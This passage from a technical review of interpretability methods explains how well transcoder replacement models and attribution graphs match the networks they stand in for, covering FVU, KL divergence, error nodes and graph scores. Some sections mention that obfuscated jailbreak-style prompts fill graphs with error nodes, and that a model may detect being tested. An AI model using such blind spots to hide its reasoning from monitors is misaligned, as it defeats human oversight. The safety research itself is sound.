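where $\bar{y}$ is the layer's average output. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than giving the average output every time. Values above 1 are possible. The division is there because some layers have much larger outputs than others. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who trained transcoders on an image generator, report an order-of-magnitude spread.

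Some papers divide by the average squared length of $y$ instead, which gives a smaller number whenever the average output isn't zero. If $\bar{y}$ has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1, a squared error of 0.5 gives an FVU of 0.5, but the other formula gives 0.05.

The other three measures concern the final predictions. Top-1 agreement is the share of token positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token. It ignores how confident either model is. KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account:

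$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability the original gives to token $t$ and $q(t)$ is the replacement's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Top-1 agreement and KL can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. Suppose the original gives "Austin" 90% and "Sacramento" 10%, while the replacement gives them 60% and 40%. The top token is the same, but the KL is 0.23. If the original instead gives them 51% and 49%, and the replacement gives them 49% and 51%, the top tokens differ but the KL is only 0.0008.

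The last measure is the change in loss. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the actual next token, averaged over a text. The expected change in loss would equal the KL if the original network had generated the text by sampling from its own predictions. On text that people wrote, the change can be zero even when the models disagree. For example, the original might give the correct token a probability of 30% at one position and 60% at another, while the replacement gives it 60% and 30%. The change in loss therefore measures how much worse the replacement predicts the text, which isn't quite the same as how much it differs from the original.

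A change in loss is also hard to interpret without a scale. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models (2025)* compares its replacement with a version of the network that has no MLPs, which sets a useful but very low minimum. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding scale in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the parameters of a small four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces, then measure how far through training the original model was when it reached the decomposed model's loss.

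The original model's final loss was 2.71. With all its pieces switched on, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, which the original had reached after about 82% of its training compute. With only the pieces judged important for each input, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after 8 to 12% of its compute. Suppose that removing the decomposed parts would have raised the loss to 7.7 (an invented figure). A loss of 3.02 would then mean that the decomposed model had recovered 94% of that increase, even though the original had reached the same loss after 8% of its training compute.

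### Which prompts to use

Researchers should take every measure on text that they didn't use to train the transcoders. The right prompts also depend on the conclusion. A random sample of ordinary text is good for comparing one transcoder with another. But a conclusion about state capitals covers a narrow set of prompts, and a replacement that does well on average text could do poorly on those. It is best to report each measure on both the random sample and the prompts that the conclusion covers.

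For the capital prompts, FVU matters most at the tokens and layers on the claimed path, such as the Texas step. Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a large error on the name of one city among small errors on common words. Top-1 agreement and KL matter most at the position where the model gives its answer, or at every position if the conclusion is about a long generated text. Measuring the change in loss requires text with a known next token, so it suits ordinary documents better than prompts written for an experiment.

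If the conclusion is about the original model's mistakes, the sample should also include prompts where it makes them. Engineers who want to know why a model sometimes names the wrong capital need to know how well the replacement matches it on those prompts. A replacement that agrees with the original only on correct answers would not help them.

### Why errors compound across layers

Researchers normally measure FVU with inputs recorded from the original network, so every layer gets a clean start. In the full replacement model, each layer also inherits the errors of earlier ones. Write $\delta^{\ell}$ for the difference between the two models' residual streams after layer $\ell$. For small differences,

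$$\delta^{\ell} \approx (I + J^{\ell})\,\delta^{\ell-1} - e^{\ell},$$

where $e^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction gap at that layer and $J^{\ell}$ describes how the layer's attention and transcoder respond to a small change in their input. Every layer adds a new error and also passes on the old one, which it may shrink or amplify.

The final error depends on both the size of each layer's error and how those errors combine. For example, if each of 18 layers adds an error of 1 unit, the errors point in unrelated directions, and later layers pass them on unchanged, the final error is about 4 units. If those errors instead all point the same way and each layer amplifies the error it receives by 10%, the final error is about 46 units, even though the layer-by-layer FVU could be the same in both cases.

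*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations? (2026)* shows the effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Replacing the MLPs in only the last two layers left its accuracy at classifying images almost unchanged, but replacing them in all layers and at all positions clearly reduced it. CLIP processes an image as a set of patches plus one extra token, and the final state of that token determines the classification. When the researchers replaced every layer's MLP for this token alone, accuracy stayed essentially the same. This result is easy to misread, because the token collects its information from the patches through attention, and the original MLPs were still processing the patches.

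Replacing only some of the layers can show where errors build up. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this for an existing 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason at length. Their adapters are small transcoders that run beside the MLPs of the model before fine-tuning and supply only what fine-tuning changed. The researchers used adapters in the first few layers, the last few, or a single layer, and kept the fine-tuned model's own layers elsewhere. The KL was always lower than with adapters in every layer. This is reassuring because it means later layers were not compensating for large early errors.

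The adapters' training loss included a term that penalized them if the final predictions changed when a hidden state from one model passed through the remaining layers of the other. This term seems to have mattered, because without it the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, even though the error in the hidden states stayed low.

### Published values and their conditions

Three published figures for top-1 agreement show how much the conditions matter.

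| Replacement | Test positions | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT with 10 million features, for an 18-layer model | Varied text, only where the original was right but less than 80% confident | 50% |
| Per-layer transcoders for Qwen3-0.6B | One answer position in each of 150 prompts about an agent's memory | 98.7% |
| Adapters for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 5 million tokens of that model's own output | 86.4% to 90.8% |

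Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement only on tokens that the original predicted correctly, and left out confident predictions because they considered them boring. Barez and colleagues report that the replacement matched the original on about 50% of these prompts, which came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Agreement would probably have been higher on an unfiltered sample. For example, if 60% of ordinary tokens are easy, and the replacement matches the original on 95% of those and 50% of the rest, overall agreement would be 77%. Keeping only tokens that the original got right may have pushed the figure up, since a replacement has to match the original's mistakes too.

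The same CLT's normalized reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% across layers, with 88 active features per token. With an error of that size, the replacement model's top token differed from the original's on half of the harder prompts. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%.

The second figure, from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, is from a much easier test. Each prompt ended partway through a structured answer, so the next token had to start a particular kind of content. In a third of the prompts, the model was choosing only among ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. The sample is also small. On 150 prompts, 98.7% means two mismatches, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99.6%. The 97.3% reported for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models means four mismatches, so these results are almost no use for ranking the models.

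The description of this test also leaves unclear whether the researchers removed the error terms. The average KL for the smallest model was 0.0004, which is remarkably low for a model with every MLP replaced. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who studied larger Qwen models with transcoders from the same collection, call those transcoders weak. Error terms left in place would explain the close match, because they guarantee a local replacement model perfect scores on all four measures on its own prompt, however bad its transcoders are. Anyone who reports an output match should therefore state that the error terms were removed.

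The adapters' seemingly strong figures need a baseline. Hu and colleagues found that the model before fine-tuning already agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens. Giving it the reasoning model's attention layers and other non-MLP parameters raised agreement to 71.5% without any adapters. Agreement reached 86.4% with the sparsest adapters and 90.8% with the densest.

To estimate an upper limit, the researchers fine-tuned ordinary MLPs to imitate the reasoning model on the same data, and these reached 91.5%. The densest adapters closed 19.3 of the 20 points between the baseline and this limit. However, this result covers only the changes made by fine-tuning. All the computation in the earlier model's MLPs is still there and is no easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues also trained the adapters to match the final predictions, which the CLT was not trained to do.

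The three percentages are therefore not directly comparable. The CLT might do better or worse than the Qwen transcoders on the memory prompts, and finding out would require testing both methods on the same network, with the same layers replaced and the same prompts.

### When reconstruction and prediction disagree

A layer's output can vary a great deal in ways that hardly affect the final prediction. For example, a layer's output might vary in two directions, one with a variance of 99 that later layers don't use, and one with a variance of 1 that determines the answer. A transcoder that reproduced only the first direction would have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.01 but get the answers wrong, while one that reproduced only the second would predict perfectly despite an FVU of 0.99.

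Shabalin and Piotrowski found a milder version of this in real networks when they compared transcoders with each layer's most active neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, the neurons alone did badly on both KL and FVU, with an FVU above 1. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders beat neurons. Adding a learned correction, one linear map per layer, brought the neurons' KL below that of the transcoders but left their FVU substantially higher. A second learned map, from the layer's input, improved the FVU but not the KL. The same pattern appeared in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

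They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without being relevant to the network's behavior. However, the comparison favors the neurons because their linear maps were trained with a penalty on KL. Transcoders with similar extra training might have done as well. Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar when they compared their own method with transcoders. Their method had a clear advantage when each used its standard training, but the advantage disappeared when they trained and tested both methods on a range of matching objectives. The transcoders tended to do well on the objective they were trained on and less well on others.

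The unequal training doesn't affect the other finding, that FVU can improve while KL stays the same. A better FVU therefore doesn't by itself show that a replacement has become a better guide to the network's predictions. KL alone is not enough either, because a replacement can reach a low KL with poor internal reconstructions, and a conclusion about the Texas step depends on what happens inside.

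### Agreeing on the answer for different reasons

Models whose predictions match closely can still differ in what those predictions depend on. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a different kind of stand-in. Researchers outside an AI company usually can't look inside its models, so they study open models and hope the findings transfer. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

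For each pair of models, the researchers computed two squared correlations. The first compared the models' log-odds for the two possible answers across 3,270 prompts. The second compared how much those log-odds changed when the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt, which shows how heavily each model relied on that sentence. The median was 0.72 for the predictions and 0.45 for the deletion effects. Repeating the measurements gave at least 0.91, so noise explains little of the shortfall. When the researchers deleted single words instead, the median for deletion effects fell to 0.17.

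Similar internals were no better as a guide. The open models' attention fell on much the same parts of the prompt, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention barely predicted which deletions would affect another (0.002).

Much of the agreement on predictions was agreement on the answer. If two models both usually answer correctly, their log-odds fall into the same two clusters, which alone produces a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the medians were much closer, at 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for deletions. Among questions that both models got right, the order reversed, with 0.21 for predictions and 0.56 for deletions when the answer was "true", and similar figures when it was "false". Output agreement is therefore not always higher than agreement on deletions, but mixing prompts with very different answers can easily inflate it.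 A test of a replacement model would have the same problem if the answer was "Austin" for half the prompts and "Sacramento" for the other half.

Averages also hid large differences between prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, it correctly identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. On the rest, it did so 47% of the time. Choosing prompts on which Qwen was confident of its answer did not improve accuracy.

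The abstract of the ICML version of *Surrogate Fidelity* describes agreement on predictions as "necessary but insufficient" for transferring findings about mechanisms between models. The evidence applies only loosely to transcoders, because the models in the paper had not been trained to imitate one another, and deleting a sentence differs from suppressing a feature. Still, it is a reason to measure the effects of changes separately, however well the predictions match.

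A replacement model can reproduce most of the variation in a network's predictions and still miss what makes the network more accurate than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model explained 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear regression on the same data. Some of the gap between the replacement and the regression was expected, because the regression was fitted directly to the costs. The gap between the replacement and the network matters more, because the network's advantage over the regression lay in the small part of its predictions that the replacement missed.

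In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linear model matched the network about equally well in those areas and in the richest 10%, with an $R^2$ of about 0.65 in both. But it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest ones, a reversal that the $R^2$ did not reflect. These experiments concern accuracy, not mechanism, but a transcoder could have the same problem. The few percent of a layer's output that it fails to reproduce could include the part a safety conclusion depends on.

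### Rejecting a replacement

A poor score can rule out using a replacement model for a particular purpose. If the full replacement model usually gives a different answer from the original on the prompts that a conclusion covers, its internal steps can't explain the original's answers to those prompts. A high FVU at the Texas step would also be a good reason not to rely on a graph that depends on that step. A mediocre average is less serious. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of more than a fifth, but interventions on the original network still confirmed the main prediction from the Dallas graph.

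A good reconstruction score alone cannot validate a replacement. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a decomposition to reflect the original's mechanisms, and one of their tests shows why. They searched for the most damaging way to switch off, fully or partly, pieces that were supposed to be unimportant for a given input. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Nobody could have predicted this damage from a loss of 2.72 on ordinary runs. They argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, so the result isn't simply a failure.

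All four measures compare the two models without intervening on either, so even a close match between their outputs is only an individual-level association. In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, an association of that kind favored the higher dose, which did more harm. A replacement with 99% top-1 agreement could be just as misleading about the effect of suppressing a feature, because that agreement was measured without suppressing any.

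## Accounting for the error terms

A test of whether the replacement model's outputs match the original network's is meaningful only if it leaves out the error terms. An attribution graph has to include them because it describes the local replacement model, so anyone who relies on a graph needs to know how much of it runs through the error nodes.

### How an error node enters the graph

Suppose a researcher traces a ten-token prompt through the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. Seventeen of its layers have an MLP, so the researcher records 170 reconstruction gaps, one for each token at each of those layers. Each gap is a vector, and the local replacement model adds it to the residual stream like any other contribution. Later features read from that stream, so the gap affects them. The edge from an error node to a feature $t$ has the weight

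$$A_{e \to t} = e^{\top} J\, w_t,$$

where $e$ is the gap, $w_t$ is the direction to which the feature responds, and $J$ is the linear map that carries a vector from one place to the other through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Edges between features have the same form, with the source feature's activation and decoder vectors in place of $e$.

No edges lead into an error node. The error $e = y - \hat{y}$ does have causes in the original network, since both terms depend on everything earlier in it. But part of that dependence runs through the original neurons, which the transcoder was supposed to replace, and nobody has broken it down into readable steps. The method therefore records the error's value on this one prompt and treats it as a constant. In the graphs of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the error nodes are sources, like the input tokens, although the computation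 actually starts only at the tokens.

### Scoring a whole graph

The edges into a feature show how much of its input comes directly from error nodes, but error can also enter several steps earlier. Ameisen and colleagues account for this with an influence matrix. For each node, they take the absolute value of every incoming edge and divide it by the sum of those absolute values. The "Texas" feature in the earlier example received 2.0, 0.7 and −0.2 from other nodes and 0.5 from error nodes. The absolute values add up to 3.4, so error nodes directly supply 15% of its input.

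Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with one row per target and one column per source. Then $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum is finite because edges only run from earlier parts of the model to later ones, so no path can go on forever.

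Take a graph with one input, one feature, one output and two error nodes. The output gets 0.7 of its input from the feature and 0.3 from error node 2. The feature gets 0.6 from the input and 0.4 from error node 1. The output's row of $B$ is then:

| Source | Route to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | direct | 0.70 |
| Error node 2 | direct | 0.30 |
| Input | through the feature | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
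| Error node 1 | through the feature | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

Every path traced back from the output ends at either the input or an error node, so the influences of the input and the error nodes add up to 1. The replacement score is the input's share, 0.42. If you walk backwards from the output, choosing each step with a probability equal to its share of the influence, the score is the chance of reaching the input without first hitting an error node.

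The completeness score is more lenient. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define it as the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. In the small graph, two nodes have inputs. The output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.7 of its input from a feature. The feature has a weight of 0.7 and gets 0.6 of its input from the prompt. So

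$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} = 0.66.$$

This average covers only nodes that have inputs. Including the input and error nodes, and counting them as fully explained because nothing unexplained flows into them, would give 0.79 for the same graph. Published completeness scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing which nodes each average includes.

Both scores take absolute values, so an error node that opposes the output counts the same as one that supports it. More seriously, both scores miss opposite effects that cancel inside an error node. Suppose one error node contains two concepts the transcoder missed, one raising the Texas feature by 3 and the other lowering it by 3. The edge from that node to the Texas feature is zero, so the graph appears fully explained at this point. On a prompt where only one of the concepts is present, the unexplained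 effect would be 3 in magnitude.

### Published scores

For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for transcoders with 10 million features in total:

| | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The two methods explain individual steps about equally well, but their replacement scores differ widely. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that shorter paths have fewer chances to meet an error node. A rough calculation supports this. If the completeness score is the fraction of each step that is explained, the fully explained fraction of a path of $n$ steps should be about that score raised to the $n$th power. The average path lengths given earlier are 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, so the predicted replacement scores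 are $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the reported values.

So most of the CLT's advantage in this comparison seems to come from having fewer steps. That is a real benefit if the original network also reaches its output in few steps. If the network takes more, the CLT has improved its score by skipping some of them.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, reports higher scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with replacement at about 0.8 and completeness at about 0.95. Its transcoders explain 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, whereas the 18-layer model's CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder that reconstructs MLP outputs less accurately can therefore get a better graph score, at least on a different network with different prompts.

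The error share also varies within a single network. In the image generator studied in *DifFRACT*, one stream processes the image and another the text prompt. For features in the image stream, earlier features supplied 46% of the input, error nodes 30% and the network's inputs 12%, while thresholds and pruning accounted for the rest. For features in the text stream, earlier features supplied 84%. An average over both streams would make the image graphs look better explained than they are.

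### What pruning costs

The graphs these scores describe are usually too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. This typically cuts the number of edges about 500-fold. Everything removed counts as error in the scores, because a reader of the pruned graph cannot see it.

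For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report what different thresholds cost:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers its completeness score by 17 points. A researcher can recover those points by going back to the larger graph, but no larger graph will show what lies in the error nodes. A report should therefore give the score both before and after pruning. Pruning can also remove a mechanism spread over 200 weak features while keeping one that works through a single strong feature, even if the two have the same total effect.

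Some features never enter the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

The diagrams in published papers are even smaller, with a handful of labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because the diagrams deliberately leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a math problem. Other tools score such diagrams and use the same names for their scores. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which uses definitions from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, completeness is the weighted share of incoming edges that come from features the researcher has grouped. Ungrouped features lower this score, so it can be much lower than Ameisen and colleagues' score for the same prompt.

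### What the error contains

A small reconstruction error can do more harm than random noise of the same size. Wes Gurnee found this in 2024 for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2 small. Replacing the network's activity with the SAE's reconstruction changed its predictions much more than moving the activity the same distance in a random direction.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed that SAE errors change the network's predictions more than random errors of the same size, but questioned the comparison. A network's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so most random directions are ones the network seldom uses. They instead moved the activations along the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same pattern of variation. The predictions then changed about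 as much as they did with the SAE's reconstruction, though the match varied between layers. SAE errors therefore lie in directions the network uses and are not unusually harmful. Anyone who judges an error vector by its length, as if it were random noise, will underestimate its effect.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to measure how much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activations the SAE reconstructs. The map's $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

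In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error, but about the same nonlinear error. This suggests that the linear error includes concepts that a larger SAE would have features for, while the nonlinear error mostly does not. SAEs trained on each kind of error weakly support this. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 points less interpretable. Neither kind of error is safe to ignore, because both made the network's predictions worse roughly in proportion to their size.

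Engels and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total error of SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues report the fitted fraction of variance unexplained as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$ for an SAE with $n$ features. The curve gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, and it levels off at 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs they measured, and it applies to one method at one layer. But if it is roughly right, making SAEs larger will not eliminate the error.

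SAE outputs from earlier components predicted up to about 10% of the total error in one SAE. In principle, an attribution graph could include these links and so explain at least some of what causes its error nodes.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a reason why part of the error persists. It contains a theorem about activity made up of one strong cue plus variation spread evenly over many dimensions. A sparse code recovers the cue easily, but if the number of active features stays fixed while the number of dimensions grows, the share of the spread-out variation that it recovers shrinks toward zero. The theorem assumes an idealized set of features, and real activity is not spread so evenly. Still, if a network recognizes a keyword and also carries out a diffuse calculation, an attribution graph could show the keyword as a clean feature and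 leave the calculation in the error nodes.

Training on narrower text can reduce the error terms. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones, and the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. It might therefore be worth training separate transcoders for a conclusion limited to medical prompts. The gain would not support a broader claim, because these SAEs were not trained on other subjects.

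Nearly all of this evidence comes from SAEs. A transcoder's error is the part of an MLP's output that it fails to predict, and this could contain different information from an SAE's error. Shi and colleagues cite a relevant result from circuits that Samuel Marks and colleagues built from SAE features. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits, while removing those for the MLP and attention outputs did less damage. This is mildly encouraging for transcoders, which replace only MLP outputs.

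### Three quantities called dark matter

Researchers often call whatever their method fails to explain "dark matter". Shi and colleagues point out that the term covers at least three quantities.

| What is unexplained | Reported value | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at one layer | up to 35%, for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | variance |
| Influence in a graph | 39%, for the CLT on the 18-layer model | weighted paths to the output |
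| Whole prompts | about three quarters, for Claude 3.5 Haiku | prompts whose graphs gave the researchers no satisfying insight |

These measures can't be converted into one another. A graph can have few error nodes and still make no sense to its readers, and a small share of the variance can account for most of an effect. Shi and colleagues describe an example of the second problem from a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who split each of the vectors a model uses to represent various concepts into two parts. One part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5%. The report used proprietary models, and nobody appears to have replicated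 it.

The second quantity is the most useful of the three for judging a conclusion drawn from a graph, because it weights each gap by its effect on the output. It still applies only to the local replacement model on one prompt.

### When error nodes hide the answer

Average scores also hide prompts on which the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malicious code, disguised with erratic capitals and scrambled spelling, which the model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal were active where the model began its reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

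They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) likewise reports that unfamiliar inputs often produce larger SAE reconstruction errors and need more active features. Results from Der and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their ordinary SAE, trained on activity at single tokens, had a normalized error of 0.162 on that kind of activity and 0.355 on activity averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. An SAE trained on such averages had an error of only 0.097, so the averages are not inherently hard to reconstruct.

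This is a serious problem for safety work because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have a reason to write strange prompts, and the error nodes are likely to dominate on those prompts. A replacement score measured on ordinary text is a poor guide to the score on such prompts.

### What the graph omits without showing it as error

The graph for the obfuscated request is full of error nodes, which are at least a visible warning. Other omissions don't change either score.

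The most important omission is how attention patterns form. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". A language model will usually continue with "Sally". Small transformers do this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The whole explanation is that the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" comes just before it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph contains edges from "Sally" in the text to features that promote saying "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

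The scores don't measure how well a graph explains attention patterns. For example, some of the small models in which researchers first studied induction heads have no MLP layers. A graph for such a model would have no transcoders and therefore no error nodes, so its replacement score would be a perfect 1, even though the graph would not explain why the induction heads attend to particular tokens.

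The multiple-choice question about World War II has the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues did extra manual work and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They conjecture that the features guide attention to option B. Nothing in the original graph indicated that anything was missing.

The scores also don't reflect inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature with an activation of zero has no outgoing edges, so it cannot lower either score even when its inactivity explains the answer.

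To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active on at least one of the two. This works when the researcher already suspects what might have been suppressed. They also propose searching for features that become active when a single other feature is removed, which would require less guesswork.

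### Error as a route around the surrogate

A clinical trial that relies on a surrogate measure can similarly miss a treatment's effects on patients when they bypass that measure. For example, cholesterol readings did not show torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone. In an attribution graph, error nodes show only where such routes end. Part of the input's effect on the output passes through features, and part may pass through computations that the transcoder missed.

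The replacement score divides up the influence on a single run, during which nothing is changed. It therefore doesn't measure the proportion of an effect that the features explain, which requires comparing what happens with and without a treatment.

Suppose the output in the small graph is 10 units, with 4.2 coming from the input through the feature and 5.8 from the error nodes. If a researcher removes the input and the feature stays above its threshold, the local replacement model predicts a fall of 4.2, because it holds the error nodes constant. In the original network, the gaps that the error nodes represent may depend on that same input. If they shrink to zero when it is removed, the output falls by all 10 units. If they don't change, it falls by 4.2. If they double, it rises by 1.6, so the prediction has the wrong sign, as in the surrogate paradox.

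An error share of 58% is therefore only a rough guide to how large an effect could bypass the features, since a gap can grow. It doesn't estimate the actual effect. Interpretability researchers can do better than trialists here by running the original network on both versions of the prompt, computing the gaps each time and comparing them. If the gaps hardly change when "Dallas" becomes "Oakland", the error nodes are probably carrying something common to both prompts, such as grammar. If they change a lot, some information about the city is bypassing the features.

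### What a low error share supports

A low error share supports a claim about which causes matter most in the local replacement model. If error nodes supply 5% of the input to the Texas and Austin features, the Dallas graph accounts for most of what drives them on that prompt. A graph-wide average is less relevant because it could be low even if error nodes supply most of the input to the Texas step. The error share can be much higher if the claim is only that Texas contributes to the answer, provided that interventions on the original network confirm it.

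Even a low error share can hide the deciding factor when two answers have close scores. Suppose a model must choose between refusing a request and complying. The score for refusing gets 19 units from features and 1 from error nodes, an error share of 5%. The score for complying gets 19.6 units, all from features. The model refuses, by 20 to 19.6, but the features alone would have made it comply, so the graph has not explained the refusal. A researcher can catch this by tracing the difference between the two scores instead of either score alone, which shows features contributing −0.6 and error nodes +1.0.

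A low error share is not enough to show that a mechanism is absent. If a graph has a low error share and no feature for deceiving the user, then nothing large came through the error nodes on that prompt, apart from effects that canceled. The mechanism could still be somewhere other than the error nodes, or pass through them on other prompts.

A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the transcoder has kept the relevant information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity while each preserves something that the other loses. For example, one might keep a signal that the model is being tested but blur the language of the prompt, while the other does the reverse. The usual statistics would not distinguish them, but only the first would be useful for judging whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

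A researcher who wants to make such a claim can check for this loss directly. They can train a simple classifier to detect the signal in the original MLP outputs, using prompts where the right answer is known, and then run it on the transcoder's reconstructions. If its accuracy drops sharply, at least some of the signal is in the reconstruction gap, and the lack of a matching feature in the graph is no evidence that the original network lacks the mechanism.

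## How a replacement can match outputs by different steps

A transcoder can closely reproduce a layer's output but compute it differently from the original network, much as two sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order by different steps. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. Proving it requires knowing the original network's steps, so the clearest demonstrations use small networks whose steps are already known.

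### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studies a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of every number in a list:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each number in the list has two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and neither depends on the other numbers. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists learns two features per number that match these two neurons almost exactly.

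Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(k\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $k$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The product $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three entries. With $k = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature has an activation of 1 on $p$ and outputs $p$ itself, but it stays at zero unless those entries add up to more than 2. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original network has nothing like it, because it treats $p$ like any other list.

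The sparsity penalty explains why the feature forms. The ordinary solution uses three active features on $p$, while the datapoint feature handles it alone. A strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, so using the datapoint feature lowers the loss by about $2\lambda$ every time $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, the average reduction is about $2\lambda r$ per example. The product of the repetition rate and the sparsity penalty determined whether datapoint features formed in Olah's experiments, which is consistent with this calculation.

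The saving makes the transcoder less accurate on other inputs, because the ordinary features now have to stay off when the input is $p$. Olah found that they had rotated to do so. The feature for the first number might become $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$, which is zero on $p$ and still correct when $x_1$ is the only nonzero number. If the other two features changed in the same way, the transcoder would turn $(0.5, 0.5, 0, \dots)$ into $(0.25, 0.25, 0, \dots)$, half the right answer. Such errors add little to the training loss if the inputs that cause them are rare enough.

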